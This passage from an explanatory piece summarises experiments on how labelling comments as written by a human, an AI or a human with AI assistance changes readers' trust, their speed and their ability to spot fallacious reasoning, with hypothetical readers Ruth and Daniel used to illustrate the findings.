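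This mistake is harder to defend than trusting a columnist who agrees with you. An author's identity can be evidence that a conclusion is true, but it has no bearing on whether the conclusion follows from the reasons given. Participants who saw either of the two labels that put the human first also finished sooner, in 25 minutes on average instead of 28. They may have examined the comments less closely, but they were about as confident in their ratings as the people who saw the AI labels.

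Participants also trusted the commenter more under the human label, with an average rating of 3.69 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.93 under the AI label and 2.83 with no label. They seem to have treated "human with AI assistance" much like "human" because they took it to mean that a person had supplied the ideas and the AI had only polished them. A writer who gets most of an argument from a chatbot could therefore gain a good deal of trust by labelling it "human with AI assistance".

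None of the labels detectably changed the ratings of sound comments. This may help explain why Gallegos and colleagues found that labels didn't affect how accurate people thought a policy message was. Their messages relied on evidence, and the researchers had corrected any factual errors, so readers had few mistakes to overlook. An AI label might matter more on a poorly argued message, although the results from Nahar and colleagues suggest that the main difference would be between a human label and the others.

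Nahar and colleagues chose neutral subjects, such as culture and digital rights, so most participants probably had no strong opinion to defend. On rent control, Ruth might overlook a fallacy in a column she agrees with, whatever the label, while Daniel, who is looking for objections, might find it even under a human byline. An AI label could then help Ruth more than Daniel. Wischnewski and Krämer did find that the AI label lowered ratings mainly among readers who agreed with the article. But they didn't vary the quality of the argument, so those readers may have become better at noticing weak reasoning or may simply have marked down anything written by a machine.
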